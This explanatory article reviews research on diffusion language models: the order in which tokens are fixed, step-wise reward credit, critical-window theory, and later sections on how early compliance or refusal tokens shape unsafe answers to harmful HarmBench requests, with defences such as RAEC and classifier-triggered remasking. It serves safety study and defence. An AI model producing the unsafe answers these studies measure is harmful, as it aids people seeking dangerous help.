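After step 2, two thirds of the words are final, but whether the model will help or decline is as open as it was at the start. Step 3 settles this, so "cannot" is the only possible word when it is fixed at step 4. If the sampler had drawn both undecided words at step 3, it would have drawn them independently, and 48% of the answers would have contradicted themselves ("Sure, I cannot help with that"). In a longer answer, a token can be final before the meaning is settled, because a reply that opens with "Sure" may still decline two sentences later.

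### An order that depends on the sampler

The expected final score and the division of its variance among steps apply to diffusion language models just as they do to image models. Unlike an image model, which starts from random noise, a language model starts every run from the same fully hidden answer, so all the variety comes from the tokens the sampler draws along the way.

Masked text diffusion also has no counterpart to the coarse-to-fine order of image diffusion. During image generation, white noise hides fine detail for longer than coarse structure, but masking is equally likely to hide a verb or a comma. Which tokens appear first depends on the model's confidence and the sampler's rule for choosing positions.

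*Diffusion Language Models Know the Answer Before Decoding* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) measured when the correct answer first became the network's top prediction, using school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark that LLaDA eventually solved. This happened within the first half of the steps for 24.2% of problems when LLaDA revealed the most confident positions first, and for 97.2% when it revealed positions in random order. The first setting also generated the text in blocks of 32 tokens from left to right, which delays anything near the end, while the second treated all 256 positions as one block. A first match could also be temporary, although the answer tokens in the paper's example changed much less often than the others.

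A diffusion language model can fix its answer before the reasoning that precedes it in the text. *Answer First, Reason Later* (2026) found that asking for explicit reasoning made this more common on GSM8K when the sampler could fill any position. When the format reserved a single token for the answer, all three models tested filled it very early. Delaying that token led to higher accuracy than delaying a reasoning token by the same amount, which is good evidence that fixing the answer early hurt accuracy.

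The tokens of ordinary text are fixed in a somewhat regular order. In *Measuring Temporal Linguistic Emergence in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), LLaDA fixed numbers earliest, after 3.4 steps on average, followed by nouns (4.1), verbs (4.5), and function words and punctuation (4.9–5.0). Simple classifiers could also recover coarse linguistic labels from the network's activity more easily than exact words. This resembles the coarse-to-fine order of image generation, but choosing among a few labels is easier than choosing among thousands of words at any step.

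### Dividing the reward among steps

Reinforcement learning for these models usually gives every token in an answer the same advantage, as Flow-GRPO does for every step of an image. DACA-GRPO changes this by measuring how much each step improves the network's predictions for the positions that remain hidden:

δ = (average log-probability after the step) − (average log-probability before it)

The probabilities are for the tokens the run eventually chose. In the example above, revealing "Sorry" raises the probability of "cannot" from 0.4 to 1, so δ is 0 − log 0.4 = 0.92. Steps 1 and 2 leave the predictions unchanged and score zero. The sampler has already computed these probabilities, so the method needs no extra network passes or reward scores.

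Each token then gets the advantage A(1 + λz), where A is the advantage of the whole answer, λ is a chosen strength, and z is the normalised δ. A confident step towards a wrong answer therefore receives a larger penalty. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues normalise δ across the batch separately at each step, so z averages zero within every step. The method therefore gives more weight to runs in which a particular step was unusually decisive, but it doesn't give decisive stages of generation more weight overall.

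The table shows accuracy on LLaDA-8B with answers of 256 tokens. Diffu-GRPO and wd1 are two existing training methods with uniform credit.

| Task | Diffu-GRPO | With step weights | wd1 | With step weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 37.1 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 39.8 |
| GSM8K | 79.2 | 80.8 | 80.6 | 81.6 |
| MBPP (programming) | 44.9 | 46.5 | 45.8 | 47.5 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 32.3 | 32.8 | 34.9 | 36.5 |
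| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 50.3 | 55.2 | 53.1 | 56.9 |
| Sudoku, per empty cell | 26.2 | 29.2 | 40.5 | 76.1 |

Most gains are between half a point and five points. The Sudoku gain is much larger, but it may largely reflect a weak baseline. Karimi Monsefi and colleagues got the 40.5% baseline by rerunning wd1 themselves, while the published wd1 score at this length is 76.4%. The full DACA-GRPO method also estimates the probability of an answer more accurately, which often raises scores further but is unrelated to how the method assigns credit.

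In *Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion LLMs with Entropy-Guided Step Selection and Stepwise Advantages*, Kunde, Doudi and colleagues (2026) reduce the computation needed for training. An exact update needs a separate network pass for each of the hundreds of steps in a generation run. They prove that the error from skipping steps is at most a constant times the skipped steps' total entropy, a measure of the network's uncertainty about the tokens. Their method, EGSPO, therefore trains only on the few steps with the highest entropy. It learned faster and reached higher final performance than training on the same number of evenly spaced or random steps. The selected steps were spread over the run, with a modest concentration in the middle.

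A second version, EGSPO-SA, adds stepwise advantages. At each selected step, it fills all the hidden positions at once with their most likely tokens, scores the result, and subtracts that score from the score of the finished answer. The difference covers everything from that state onwards, whereas the gains in image training cover one step. The score of the filled-in answer can be a poor estimate early on. In the example with two answers, filling in the most likely words always gives "Sure" and "can", so the estimated chance of a refusal is zero when it is actually 40%. A poor estimate need not bias the exact update, but it can make learning noisier.

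This table gives each method's best accuracy over three answer lengths. The method d1 uses uniform credit.

| Task | LLaDA: d1 | LLaDA: EGSPO | LLaDA: EGSPO-SA | Dream: EGSPO | Dream: EGSPO-SA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku | 22.1 | 93.6 | 94.3 | 90.3 | 90.6 |
| Countdown | 42.2 | 82.4 | 85.2 | 76.6 | 82.4 |
| GSM8K | 82.1 | 86.1 | 85.0 | 82.3 | 86.1 |
| MATH-500 | 40.2 | 39.0 | 41.6 | 50.4 | 47.8 |
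| HumanEval | 37.8 | 40.2 | 44.5 | – | – |
| MBPP | 44.7 | 50.6 | 51.1 | – | – |

EGSPO gives all its selected steps the same reward, so comparing it with EGSPO-SA isolates the effect of stepwise credit. The effect is clearest on Countdown and mixed on mathematics. Kunde and colleagues suggest that a half-finished puzzle predicts the final score better than half-finished reasoning does. EGSPO already showed a large improvement over d1 on the puzzles without stepwise credit, and d1 also approximates the probabilities of its answers more crudely.

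### Critical windows in discrete data

The theory of critical windows began with continuous data. In *Dynamical Regimes of Discrete Diffusion Models*, Takahashi, Takahashi and Kabashima (2026) derive the speciation time, when a run commits to a class, for sequences of N values that are each +1 or −1. In one class the values average m, and in the other −m. Noise flips each value with probability β/2 per step, and the predicted time is

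t_S = log Λ/(2β), with Λ ≈ 4Nη(1 − η)m²

where η is the share of data in the first class. Λ is again the variance along the direction in which the data vary most. With N = 10,000, m = 0.8, β = 0.0001 and equal classes, Λ is about 6,400 and t_S about 43,800 steps. By then, each value agrees with its original only 50.6% of the time, yet 10,000 such weak hints are enough to begin separating the classes. In cloning tests on simulated data with equal classes, two copies made at t_S ended in the same class 77% of the time, almost the same as in the Gaussian example with dogs and wolves.

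The derivation assumes two classes, long sequences, a perfectly trained network and random flips, and does not apply to masking. In these data, a single visible value favours its class by nine to one, and two that agree favour it by 81 to one. A masked model would therefore usually fix the class after revealing a few of the 10,000 positions.

Chen and Wang (2026) give an algorithm for finding a window without knowing its location in *Parallelism, critical windows, and separations among diffusion language models*. Their data are a random collection of sequences of d values, each +1 or −1, and the size of the collection is unknown. For noise that flips values, the algorithm works from high noise to low:

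1. Draw a random sequence x and ask the network for m, its average guess at the clean sequence.
2. Calculate T = x·m − de^(−t). If the noise hides the data completely, m is x multiplied by e^(−t), and T is close to zero.
3. Repeat with other random sequences and take the median of T.
4. Stop when the median is clearly negative. The network's guess then reflects particular sequences in the collection, which a random x matches less well.

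The sampler can start just above the window, cross it in small steps and then read off the answer. This takes about √d network passes, ignoring logarithmic factors and the dependence on the required accuracy. A similar algorithm works for Gaussian noise.

The window is much narrower for masked models. If the collection has 2^k sequences, each visible value halves the number that still fit. About 1,000 sequences fit when k − 10 values are visible. When k + 10 are visible, the chance that any wrong sequence fits is about 0.1%, so nearly the whole transition takes about 20 positions, regardless of sequence length. With random flips, the number of flipped values varies by roughly √d between noisy copies, which widens the window. Chen and Wang prove that sampling from a masked model can require about d passes, because small errors in the network can hide all useful information outside the window.

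Their algorithm relies on very accurate predictions and on knowing that the data are random sequences of this kind. These sequences have no topics or tones, so the window marks where the state is enough to identify one complete sequence. Neither theory gives the step at which LLaDA's refusal of a request becomes fixed.

### How early tokens affect safety

In *Beyond Token Positions*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal words such as "sorry" while LLaDA and Dream responded to harmful requests. These words were most often the top prediction within the first 8% of the steps, at positions near the start of the answer.

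To separate the effect of when tokens are fixed from the effect of where they appear, the team put a refusal sentence into the answer before the first step. In LLaDA's base version, which lacks safety training, unsafe answers fell from 86% to 8% when the sentence was at the beginning and to 42% when it was three quarters of the way through. In the safety-trained versions, early tokens that pointed towards compliance increased unsafe answers. An early token can therefore influence the whole answer from any position, though it has the most influence at the start.

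The researchers also committed a single refusal word at different steps. On the base models, most of the benefit had disappeared after step 8. However, the test changed a run only if the refusal word was already the top prediction somewhere at that step. This condition may have been met less often at later steps, which would exaggerate the decline.

In 98% of the LLaDA runs that ended in an unsafe answer, a refusal word was at some point the top prediction in one of the first 16 positions, but the sampler fixed one in only 4% of these runs. The refusal signal lasted 7 steps on average, compared with 21 in safe runs. Its duration can therefore help a monitor distinguish unsafe runs from safe ones, while its presence alone is almost useless for this.

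The team's defence, RAEC, commits a refusal word early in the run if that word's signal has stayed strong for three consecutive steps. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, RAEC reduced unsafe answers from 28.8% to 23.3% for LLaDA and from 10.0% to 5.3% for Dream. Accuracy on mathematics and news classification hardly changed. Those tests do not include harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, where unnecessary refusals are most likely.

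### Samplers that can hide a token again

If an early token causes the problem, a sampler can also mask it again. *Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) measured how long risk persists by scoring LLaDA's internal representation of each token for harmfulness. In runs that ended unsafely, 80% of the tokens that were risky when they were fixed were still risky 32 steps later. Even in runs that ended safely, 64% were. The tokens could not change, so any drop in their risk came from changes in the text around them.

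Their defence uses a small classifier to check the first block of 32 tokens in a 128-token answer, once the model has generated that block. If the classifier flags it, the sampler hides the block again along with 80% of the prompt, and the model regenerates the hidden text while the method steers its activations towards safety. Averaged over three types of attack on HarmBench, the share of unsafe answers fell from 50.4% to 24.9% for LLaDA, but only from 21.3% to 19.3% for Dream. Hiding most of the prompt might also produce safe answers that no longer address the request.

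Other methods use remasking to correct ordinary mistakes:

- RemeDi, from *Don't Settle Too Early* (2025), trains the model to score its confidence in each token, hides the doubtful ones and predicts them again with more context.
- *Targeted Remasking* (2026) selects likely errors from the model's existing predictions, without further training. It hides them instead of overwriting them directly.
- D3IM, the sampler in *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026), rebuilds the answer from the current predictions at every step, so a visible token can stay, change or disappear. It works well only if the model's confidence is reliable when the text contains its own errors, and the paper adds training for that purpose.

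With these samplers, a token is not necessarily fixed when it first appears. One can identify the last step at which it changed only after the run ends, and the token may still have been open to change after that step. Finding out when it became fixed requires an intervention, as it does for images. *The Answer Is Not the State* (2026) studies one such test, in which new evidence arrives after the model has committed to a rationale or an answer. Another test is to hide some tokens again at different steps and compare the results. In the LLaDA experiments on ordinary text, hiding tokens again had the greatest effect in the middle of the run, and most of the changes were near the hidden positions.
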